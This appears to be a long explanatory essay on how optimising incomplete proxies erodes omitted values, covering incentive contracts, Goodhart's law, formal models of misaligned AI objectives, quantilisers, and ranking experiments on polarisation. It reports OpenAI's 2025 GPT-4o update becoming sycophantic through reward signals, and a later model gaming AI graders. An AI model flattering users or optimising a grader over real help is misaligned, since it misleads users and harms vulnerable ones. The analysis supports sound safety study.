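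Giving up the common scale causes problems of its own. If a decision-maker can only count the values on which each option wins, the results may go round in a circle. Walasek and Brown show this with three apartments, here called A, B and C:

| What matters | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A | B | C |
| Rent | B | C | A |
| Size | C | A | B |

Among three options, A beats B on location and size, B beats C on location and rent, and C beats A on rent and size. A team that compared three designs in pairs, by counting the criteria each one wins, could also end up with no winner.

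Jonathan Baron thinks trade-offs are difficult in practice but possible in principle. In his example, a pregnant woman has a dangerous brain infection, and the treatment raises her risk of miscarriage by 1 in 100,000. She would accept the treatment without hesitation, which suggests she can compare the two risks. Walasek and Brown answer that she could make the same choice without a common scale, for instance by following a simple rule that considers only one of the values.

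A more practical reply is that every decision implies weights, even if no one writes them down. If the team chooses X, it acts as though community counted for less than privacy and accessibility together. This is a good reason to work out the implied weights, because a team that calls community its highest priority and then chooses X should have to explain the choice.

But implied weights only describe a choice and don't prove that the team had a scale in mind. A single choice is also consistent with a wide range of weights, and several choices may not fit any set of weights. Suppose the team chooses X over Y and later prefers a design scoring 4, 4 and 4 to one scoring 5, 5 and 3. In a weighted sum, the first choice means community counts for less than the other two values together, and the second means it counts for more. The team may have been careless, or it may have a reason that a weighted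 sum can't express, for example that the second decision affected newcomers more.

### Money, scores or discussion

The choice of evaluation method also affects which values the team can take into account.

| Method | How it compares X and Y | Values it can register | Values it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Converts all effects into money and adds them up | Those that people can price consistently, such as staff time | Those that people won't or can't price |
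| Multi-criteria analysis | Scores each value on its own scale, then applies a rule like those above | Any value on the list that has an indicator | Those that nobody listed, or that other values outweigh |
| Deliberation | Has people discuss the designs and give reasons | Also those that have no indicator | Concerns of people who are absent or reluctant to speak |

Cost-benefit analysis can show that neither of two designs is worth its cost, whereas ranking them shows only which is better. But if willingness to pay depends on how much money people have, the analysis gives richer residents more influence. It also works poorly for protected values, which people refuse to trade for money.

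Multi-criteria analysis lets the team include community without putting a price on it, so it suits most of the platform's values better than cost-benefit analysis, provided the team publishes the scores along with the result. If the team publishes only a weighted total, community can disappear as it did in the average at the start.

In a discussion, residents can question the options themselves. They might ask why X does so badly on community, then ask the engineers to design an option with X's privacy and fewer drawbacks. The result is hard to repeat, though, because another group may reach a different view, just as the two workshops on the lung disease app differed on staff shortages.

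The team can combine methods. Residents could first discuss which values belong on the list and where the floors should be. The team could then score the designs that pass and work out their costs in money. This order prevents the team from using a low price or a high average score to justify a design that residents have already found unacceptable. It also lets people raise objections based on evidence that nobody has turned into a score.

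### When an average hides a minority

Combining people's answers can erase a value in the same way as combining indicators. Suppose the platform considers requiring real names and asks 100 residents to rate the idea from 1 to 5. Ninety give it a 4. The other ten are hiding from violent former partners and give it a 1, because they would have to leave the platform. The average is (90 × 4 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 3.7, which looks like general approval. The average would also be 3.7 if 70 residents gave the idea a 4 and 30 gave it a 3, but then nobody would have a serious objection.

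The scale also doesn't show how much is at stake. The ten residents can't give a score below 1, and someone who just thinks real names look untidy might also give a 1. If the team required an average of at least 3, the proposal would pass unless each of the ten residents' scores counted more than four and a half times as much as each other resident's. The ten would also lose a majority vote, by 90 to 10.

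Averaging ratings makes sense only if a 1 means the same to everyone. Walasek and Brown cite the economist Kenneth Arrow, who assumed that nobody can compare one person's well-being with another's. In that case, the team can use only people's rankings of the options, and Arrow proved that no method can combine these into a consistent group ranking while meeting a few plausible conditions of fairness. The team could reject his assumption, since it seems reasonable to say that being found by a violent former partner is worse for one person than reading an anonymous insult is for another. But the team would have to make that judgment openly, because the ratings don't contain it.

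The first remedy is to publish the spread of the answers along with the average, and to ask people who give the lowest score for their reasons. The team could also set a minimum score for each affected group, so that a benefit to the majority can't make up for serious harm to a few. This gives small groups a veto, so the team has to decide which groups should have one. Ten residents might give a proposal a 1 because it would let tenants join the platform. They would lower the average as much as the ten who are in hiding, but they have a much weaker claim to protection.

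## What optimisation does to values left out of the objective

A value left out of a formula is not always lost. Newcomers may feel welcome because the neighbours are kind, even if the neighbourhood platform's ranking formula gives no weight to whether they do. But when a person or a program works hard to raise the quantities that the formula does count, this can leave less time, money or space in the feed for the omitted value if it needs the same resources.

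### Paying teachers for test scores

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test results. The tests cover basic skills but miss curiosity, creative thinking and much of how well pupils express themselves. Supporters expected this pay scheme to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests missed.

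In the model, a teacher divides her effort between the two kinds of teaching, and her pay is

pay = fixed wage + *a* × measured result.

If *a* is positive, an hour on basic skills raises her pay but an hour on curiosity doesn't. If the two are equally tiring, she does best by spending no time on curiosity. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so without a bonus she would still teach, and she would divide her hours as the school asked.

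They prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract, using the example of a builder who renovates a home. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worthless to the owner if the builder ignores these unmeasured qualities. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the job worthless, because the builder attends only to the deadline. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, since the builder would neglect the deadline and work less. The best contract therefore has neither a bonus nor a penalty, so *a* is zero.

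This result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. In a more general version, if the risk of an unlucky test result doesn't matter, the best bonus is

*a* = *B*₁ − *k* × *B*₂.

Here *B*₁ is the value of an extra hour on basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of an extra hour on everything else, and *k* is the number of hours on everything else that each extra hour on basic skills displaces. Suppose both kinds of hour are worth 10. If an hour on basic skills displaces a full hour of the rest, the best bonus is 0, and if it displaces half an hour, the best bonus is 5. *k* is negative if working on basic skills leads a teacher to spend more time on the rest, perhaps because pupils who read fluently are easier to interest in a discussion. If *k* = −0.5, the best bonus is 15, which is more than the 10 that the measured hour is worth by itself.

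Fast-food chains seem to follow the advice about competing tasks. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees pay the chain at most 10% of sales and also gain if the restaurant becomes more valuable. A bonus might lead a manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure. These pay arrangements fit the model, but the chains could have other reasons for them.

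### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe how relying on a measure can damage it. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to how much schoolchildren's test scores improved. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the test, so the scores no longer showed what the children had learned.

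Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem can arise without cheating or a flawed measure. Suppose a test measures basic skills perfectly and nobody cheats. Scores rise because the pupils read better, but their curiosity suffers because the extra reading time was taken from discussions. Stricter supervision would have caught the Texarkana contractors but would not help these pupils. The second half of Campbell's law, about distorting the process, covers both cases.

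A school can avoid the problem by paying a fixed wage. The platform's engineers don't have that option, because a ranking program needs an objective to rank anything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who write contracts, since both can only partly translate what they intend into something they can implement.

### A model of an incomplete objective

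Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model of what follows when the translation is incomplete:

- The state of the world consists of *L* attributes that people care about. More of any attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible value.
- Resources are limited. More of any attribute uses up more of them, so some combinations aren't feasible.
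- The designer gives the program a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, fewer than *L*.
- The program changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can get. If there is no highest level, the proxy goes on rising without limit.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process converges to a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value in that state.

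To prove this, suppose the program reached a maximum of the proxy in a state where an omitted attribute, say community well-being, was still above its minimum. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources without changing the proxy, and the program could use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy does count. The new state would be feasible and have a higher proxy value, so the first state can't have been the maximum.

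The program can reduce community well-being without any tendency to attack it, because the omitted value uses resources that could raise the proxy and the objective has no penalty for taking them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state isn't necessarily bad, since people may gain more from the counted attributes than they lose on the others.

### Two values out of four

The main example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality (whether interactions are meaningful), diversity of content, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designer puts only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy.

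Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system starts with a chronological feed that has plenty of diversity and well-being. Optimising the proxy can then take this path:

| Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

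The proxy and the total both rise at first. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising but the total falls, ending below its starting value.

This is because each further gain in revenue and engagement quality brings a larger loss of diversity and well-being. In the first row, the loss is only a seventh of a small gain. In the second row the two are equal, and in the third the loss is seven times the gain. The last step is the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the proxy while taking 1.9 off the total and removing what was left of diversity and well-being.

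Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually falls whichever two attributes the proxy contains. Suppose the designer had put the two social values, diversity and well-being, into the proxy and left out the other two attributes. From the same start, the proxy would rise from 14 to 14.1, while the total would fall from 16 to 14.1 without rising first.

The total is higher when the proxy includes three of the four attributes. If only community well-being is missing, the other three end at 5.8 each and the total is 17.3, above the starting value of 16. Someone who looked only at the total would call this a success, although no community well-being would be left. The average for the platform's two designs hid a loss in the same way.

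### Why early gains mislead

Suppose the team tests the proxy before relying on it. Between the first and second rows, the proxy rises by 8 and the total by 4. If residents also say in a survey that the platform is getting better, the team will conclude that the proxy works, and over that range it does. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls such a proxy "locally valid" because raising it also raises true value near the starting point.

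But the team has tested the proxy in one set of conditions and will use it in others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that if a proxy and a target tend to rise together in existing data, that is limited evidence of an association and doesn't establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. A proxy needs testing under the same pressure it will face in use. The paper also stresses that stronger optimisation doesn't always make things worse, because the effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

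A team that watches only the proxy gets no warning when the total peaks, because nothing happens to the proxy at that point. The omitted values do provide a warning, since community well-being has already fallen from 7 to 5 by the second row, while the total is still improving. A team that interviewed residents about well-being itself could have noticed the decline then. It might reasonably have accepted the decline in return for the gains, but it would have known it was making that trade.

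The values in the table come only from the formulas, but the pattern also occurs in practice. Neth cites 2023 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a system was trained against a simplified model of the reward, and its true performance followed a similar curve.

### How much worse it can get

In the ranking example, the floor of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 covers worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall much further. It assumes that, for any given level of total value, however low, a world changed far enough in any direction becomes either infeasible or worse than that level. If this holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough, maximising any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually brings total value below the given level.

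The condition tends to hold when each further gain in an attribute brings less benefit or uses more resources than the last. The result holds whichever attributes the designer picked and however the program searches. If the condition fails, a program can maximise at least one incomplete proxy while total value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Neth raises two objections. First, the theorem shows that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low enough, but they may not be that low. Suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 5, 5), with a total of 12 and some resources unused. Optimising revenue and engagement quality still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The total rises to 14.1, so the platform is better off by this measure.

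Second, the condition excludes any way of valuing the world in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than, say, −100, the world can change without end in some directions while staying feasible and no worse than −100. Yet optimising a proxy can do harm even if the possible harm is limited.

Neth proposes a less demanding condition, which is that some omitted value is above its minimum today and every feasible world with that value at its minimum would be worse than today's. By Theorem 1, full optimisation drives the value to its minimum, so if the process settles, people end up worse off than they started. The platform's team could judge whether the condition holds without any formula, by asking residents whether any amount of revenue, engagement and diversity could make up for having no community well-being. If they say no, the team has a good reason not to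 let a program maximise those three without limit.

Neth's condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the ranking example, the total can reach 17.3 without any community well-being, above the starting value of 16, so the condition fails for well-being. It fails for diversity in the same way. Optimising the two-attribute proxy still lowers the total to 14.1, because it removes well-being and diversity together.

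### Testing the assumptions

All these results assume that the attributes compete for resources. Some improvements don't involve this competition, such as repairing a reply button that often fails. A platform with many such faults can raise its proxy for a long time without harming the values the proxy leaves out. The risk grows as the easy repairs run out, so before approving a change, the team could ask where the gain will come from. For example, replies might increase because a repair lets people post them, or because the change moves arguments up the page.

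The model also leaves out any direct link between an omitted value and a counted one. Residents may leave a platform that has become unpleasant, and advertisers pay less when there are fewer residents. Suppose we add such a link by capping revenue at the level of community well-being. The program then ends at about 4.1 for revenue, 8.2 for engagement quality, 0 for diversity and 4.1 for well-being, for a total of 16.3 instead of 14.1. The link protects well-being only as far as revenue depends on it, and it does not protect diversity.

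Such a link can also be too slow or too weak to help. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of watch time, users stayed until the videos had removed almost all the benefit to them. The man in the bus shelter brings the platform no revenue, so it has none to lose by humiliating him.

The third assumption is unlimited optimisation. The theorems describe where the process ends up but, as Neth notes, not how quickly it gets there. A team that adjusts its formula by hand twice a year might never get past the second row of the table, while a program that tests thousands of variants a day might do so in a week. Chance events and other people's actions can also keep a program from reaching the extreme. Holmstrom and Milgrom's result differs because a teacher can reallocate her hours as soon as the bonus starts.

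### When every value is in the formula

Neth's other main objection is that leaving attributes out is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. A proxy can also include every attribute but combine them too simply, for example by adding up two values because nobody knows how much weight each deserves. Or it can measure something that people don't care about in itself but that usually correlates with what they do care about.

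Users' ratings of a chatbot are a proxy of this last kind, because people usually rate helpful answers highly. People also like answers that flatter them, which Neth sees as why models trained on such ratings come to produce flattering answers, as GPT-4o did after an update in 2025. Theorem 1 can be extended to these proxies. If helpfulness and ratings compete for resources and the program maximises ratings alone, helpfulness falls to its minimum, however closely the two were correlated before. This is a worst case, since in practice an answer that helps nobody would probably get poor ratings.

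*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines proxies that include every attribute people care about but trade them off wrongly. In its model, training guarantees that an AI system's objective rises with each of these attributes. Provided there are limits to what is feasible, every state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls is the best possible state according to some such objective. A powerful enough optimiser with that objective will reach that state, so the outcome can be as bad as the worst of these states.

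Their example is a system that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, with an objective that rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. The system can buy cheap ingredients and serve many bad meals, or buy expensive ones and serve a few good meals. If it serves as many meals as possible and customers are completely dissatisfied, it can't raise satisfaction without serving fewer meals. Some objective that rewards both meals and satisfaction therefore leads to this outcome.

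The ranking example shows how wrong the trade-offs have to be. The program maximises a weighted sum of all four attributes, while true value is still their unweighted sum.

| Weights (revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being) | Final state | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 1.4, 1.4 | 16.6 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 |
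| 100, 1, 1, 1 | 10.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 10.3 |

A very bad set of weights does more damage than leaving out two values. But moderate mistakes do little harm in this example, because the last bit of diversity or well-being takes up hardly any resources. If the attributes traded at a fixed rate of one for one, weights of 2 to 1 would be enough to drive diversity and well-being to zero.

Cross and colleagues say they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. The worst outcome, in which the program ends in the state people like least, requires an unusual set of feasible states. The result still matters for a team that is trying to find an indicator for every value, because it shows that a complete list doesn't make unlimited optimisation safe.

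An objective that matches people's values in nearly every case can still lead to the worst outcome. In another example from the same source, a program sets two switches at a railway junction, with four possible outcomes. People value these at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The program's objective has the same values for the first three, but gives the crash a 1. A test that tolerates one wrong value in four would pass this program. Because the program maximises its objective, it always causes a crash, whereas picking outcomes at random would cause one a quarter of the time.

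### Changing the proxy as conditions change

The models support two kinds of remedy: repeatedly updating the proxy and optimising less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base their version of the first on each attribute's sensitivity, meaning how much value it adds per unit of resources used. At the start of the ranking example, revenue and engagement quality have seven times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being, so the designer should put them in the proxy. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop. If the program overshoots, diversity and well-being become the more sensitive pair, and the designer should put them in the proxy instead.

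Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each such step improves total value under two conditions. The program must not waste resources, for instance by destroying diversity without gaining any revenue. It must also change the world slowly compared with how often people check and correct the program. A company that updates its ranking model every hour but asks residents about their well-being once a year fails the second condition.

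Neth accepts the general idea but points out that this version requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters at each moment. The designer left community well-being out of the proxy because it was hard to measure. If people could measure everything well, they would have little need for a proxy.

Neth's alternative, "chill optimization", is less demanding. The team optimises the best proxy it has, watches whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops to look for a better proxy if they are getting worse. On the path in the first table, it would stop soon after the second row. The team never has to quantify well-being, but it does have to notice whether things are improving, which can be difficult. Harm may take years to appear, or a bitter local election may make residents unhappy while the platform is helping. Stopping also requires that people can still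 switch the system off, and a company may have reasons to continue even when it knows the proxy is failing.

### Optimising less

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a rule that the program must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. If the proxy values the counted attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. From (1, 1, 5, 5), where some resources are unused, the program could raise revenue and engagement quality to 5 each and reach the best possible total of 20. From (1, 1, 7, 7), where all resources are in use, it couldn't change anything, even though moving some resources would be an improvement. In the model, combining the rule with regular updates of the proxy solves this problem, and the process converges on the best state. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that in practice it is hard to make a program leave alone a long list of things that nobody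 has written down.

Cross and colleagues suggest designs that don't maximise. One is the quantiliser, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which picks at random from a top share of the options instead of always taking the best one. For example, the platform could generate 1,000 possible feeds, score them all by the proxy, and show one at random from the top 100. The highest-scoring feed may have given up all community well-being for a last bit of revenue, and the program would rarely pick it. The average score would be somewhat lower. The method helps only if most of the top 100 feeds are reasonable, because if all of them are full of arguments, residents will still see one that is. Cross and colleagues base their suggestion on their results about maximisers and don't prove that quantilisers avoid the problem.

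Holmstrom and Milgrom propose splitting jobs that combine easily measured tasks with other tasks. One worker does the easily measured tasks and gets a strong bonus, and another does the rest with little or no bonus. The platform could similarly reserve two of the first ten places in the feed for posts that a moderator chooses without seeing the engagement scores. The program can't fill those two places, however hard it optimises. This protects a value that needs space in the feed, such as help for newcomers, but not the dignity of someone whom residents discuss in the other eight posts.

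## Detecting a missing value and adding it to a running system

A team can reserve places in a feed for a neglected value only if it knows which value it is neglecting. Companies sometimes find out only after release, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

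OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model uses memory and included newer data.

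| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before release | Most tests looked good, and the few users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI released the update. |
| 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and changed its standing instructions late that night. |
| 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. |
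| 2 May | OpenAI published its account of what went wrong. |

None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether vague unease should stop a launch when the figures were good. It went ahead with the launch and later called that decision "the wrong call".

### Where the value was lost

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, so the people deciding on the release had no indicator for it.

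The value also lost weight in training. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check and that the changes together weakened this signal's influence, although each had looked beneficial alone. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' approval gives them 4 and 9. If approval has a share *s* of the total weight, then

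honest answer = 8 × (1 − *s*) + 4 × *s* = 8 − 4*s*

flattering answer = 6 × (1 − *s*) + 9 × *s* = 6 + 3*s*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once *s* is above 2/7, or about 0.29. Suppose three changes each add 0.1 to *s*. An engineer who tests them one at a time finds that the honest answer scores higher each time, by 7.6 to 6.3. With all three in place, the flattering answer scores higher, by 6.9 to 6.8. OpenAI did not give the actual weights in its account, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

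The trial with users was badly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two responses people preferred, and by how much they used the model. The update had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, so a good result may have shown little more than that the training had worked. Similarly, two crime predictions can agree because both are based on arrests.

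The expert testers' unease was justified this time, but testers may also dislike a new style simply because it is new. A company that stopped every launch that felt wrong to someone would release very little. It could instead delay the launch for a few days while the testers collect the replies that bothered them and look for what these have in common. With GPT-4o, this might have helped them identify the problem as sycophancy before the public did.

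OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also noted that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't focused on this. A value can therefore become more important without any change to the software. Flattery is a nuisance to someone fixing a spreadsheet, but it can seriously harm someone deciding whether to stop taking medication.

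### What OpenAI tests now

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of whether the model deceives users and mental-health tests in which simulated users pressure the model. None of the headings on health, hallucinations or alignment mentions sycophancy, although tests under other names may cover it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) adds a benchmark called MentalHealthBench. Mental-health tests may protect people in distress, but they would probably miss a model that tells a healthy person a bad business plan is brilliant.

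Both documents also list a test that uses cases flagged by users to check for hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. This turns complaints into an indicator, at least for problems that users can recognise, though people who enjoy being flattered are unlikely to flag flattery.

Users were happy with GPT-4o, but some experts had doubts. The reverse seems to have happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, considers the model highly intelligent but reports that most feedback on it was negative. He finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly and poor at working out what the user wanted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the release that it had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". Mowshowitz is a commentator, and the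 reactions he collects aren't a representative sample.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of its model. A social media company that has ranked posts by engagement for years may have no earlier version that served the missing value, and would then have to add that value to its current system.

Much of the research on how to do this concerns affective polarisation, which is dislike of people who support the opposing political party. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023) introduced a way to turn social scientists' measures of antidemocratic attitudes directly into objectives for ranking. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, then tried this approach on people's own feeds on X:

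1. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the posts in their feed to the researchers' server.
2. The server picked out the political posts. A language model checked each for eight things: hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for political violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of other people, social distance from opponents, and biased judgment of political facts.
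3. A post with at least four of these counted as polarising.
4. In one experiment, the server moved such posts far down the feed. In another, it inserted extra ones that fitted the participant's own politics.

The study covered 1,256 Americans who supported one of the two main parties. They all used their normal feed for three days. Those not in a control group then used a changed feed for a week in the summer of 2024. The table shows the difference from the control group in each experiment.

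| | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while reading the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while reading the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise. With fewer polarising posts, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But chance is a less likely explanation because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects, as the researchers had predicted. The effects on anger and sadness no longer showed up in the survey after the experiment.

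Engagement did not change significantly, but the experiment was too small to show that a platform could make this change without losing engagement. People who saw fewer polarising posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group, a difference that would matter to a company if it were real. Piccardi and colleagues expect any effect to be small but accept that a larger study might find one. They tested only people who use X in a desktop browser and see at least some political content, and they ran the experiment during an election campaign.

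The rule that a post needs four of the eight features is a value judgment. A post that calmly defended violence against opponents but showed none of the other seven features would score 1, and the server would not move it.

### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested several ways to add a value. Its organisers held a competition for new ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the results for 9,386 people, randomly assigned to one of the five algorithms or to a control group. A browser extension changed what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election.

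The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people normally differ from one another. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarisation | Positive experiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and outrage | **−0.042** | −0.016 |
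| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that contradict stereotypes about the parties | −0.020 | **−0.064** |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets | **−0.044** | **−0.068** |
| All five together | | **−0.027** | **−0.038** |

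The overall fall in polarisation, 0.027 standard deviations, is very small. As part of this, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues equate this with two and a half years of the long-term rise. In a study with ten main outcomes, one result at this level of significance isn't conclusive. The evidence is stronger because all five estimates are in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues also reduced polarisation by changing feeds. The differences between the rankers may be due to chance, so the study can't show which works best.

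Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.20 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These changes are around 7% of the time spent on Facebook and 11% on each of the others, because participants averaged only about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook, 1.8 on Reddit and 3 on X in the browsers that the study tracked. Stray and colleagues call the effects small, but a manager at Facebook would be unlikely to consider a 7% loss small. The increase on X shows that a platform's existing ranking doesn't necessarily maximise even the time people spend there.

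People also reported slightly worse experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be unpleasant to read and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. The second explanation can't apply to Add News, which had the largest decline but removed nothing. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* adds that the organisers hadn't put the rankers through a proper cycle of user testing. The decline was larger among Democrats than among other participants.

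A platform might achieve more than the experiment did. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their reading, and politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently for a few thousand participants, as they might if a platform changed everyone's feed. Some of the team are now building ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which would let people use such feeds outside an experiment.

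### What the Challenge counted as an improvement

The organisers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to decide what would count as better before any ranker ran. In *Dependent Variables*, they name conflict, information and well-being as their areas of interest, and explain that they couldn't measure everything they wanted because people will answer only a limited number of questions. Their ten main outcomes included polarisation, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for violence, empathy with opponents, mental health, knowledge of the news, experiences on the platforms and time spent there. Teams could propose extra questions. If a ranker made people lonelier in a way the questions didn't cover, the results would not have shown it.

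Each outcome also needed a definition. The thermometer part of the polarisation index measures how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Suppose two people each rate their own party 80 and the other party 20. The first then raises the other party to 30, while the second lowers her own to 70. The gap falls from 60 to 50 for both, although the second person dislikes her opponents as much as before. In the Challenge, the estimates for the two kinds of change were about equal in size, and neither was significant by itself. Someone who cares about relations between the parties might count only warming towards the other party as an improvement, while someone worried about blind loyalty would count both changes.

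The index therefore differs from the measure Piccardi and colleagues report, which is warmth towards opponents. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points directly with the 2.1 points in that study, but part of the 1.5 may come from people liking their own party less.

The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, support for political violence, beliefs about opponents' support for it, empathy or knowledge of the news. For well-being, the estimate was −0.003 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.019, which gives a plausible range of about −0.04 to +0.03. The rankers therefore didn't change well-being much, but they could have raised or lowered it by as much as they reduced polarisation.

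The well-being questions came from the WHO-5, a short mood questionnaire on how often people have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and found their daily life interesting. These are sensible questions about a person, but the answers would not show whether neighbours had started to help each other. The result closest to community well-being was a small rise in trust in other people in general, which the team had registered as a secondary outcome.

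### Value judgments inside the classifiers

The rankers also depend on millions of judgments that language models made about individual posts. Uprank Bridging averages six scores for each post: reasoning, personal story, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. The version that also moves toxic posts down subtracts points for fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage, alienation, toxicity, attacks on people's identity, insults and threats.

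Two invented posts on the neighbourhood platform, with scores from 0 to 1, illustrate how these two rankers would treat content. In one, a tenant describes a winter without heating and calls the landlord a crook. In the other, a resident politely thanks everyone who came to the cake sale.

| | Tenant's post | Cake sale post |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scores, each with weight 1/6 | Reasoning 0.6, personal story 0.9 | Shared interests 0.6, respect 0.6 |
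| Total under Uprank Bridging | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Moral outrage, weight −1/18 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Insult, weight −1/8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total with toxic posts moved down | 0.15 | 0.20 |

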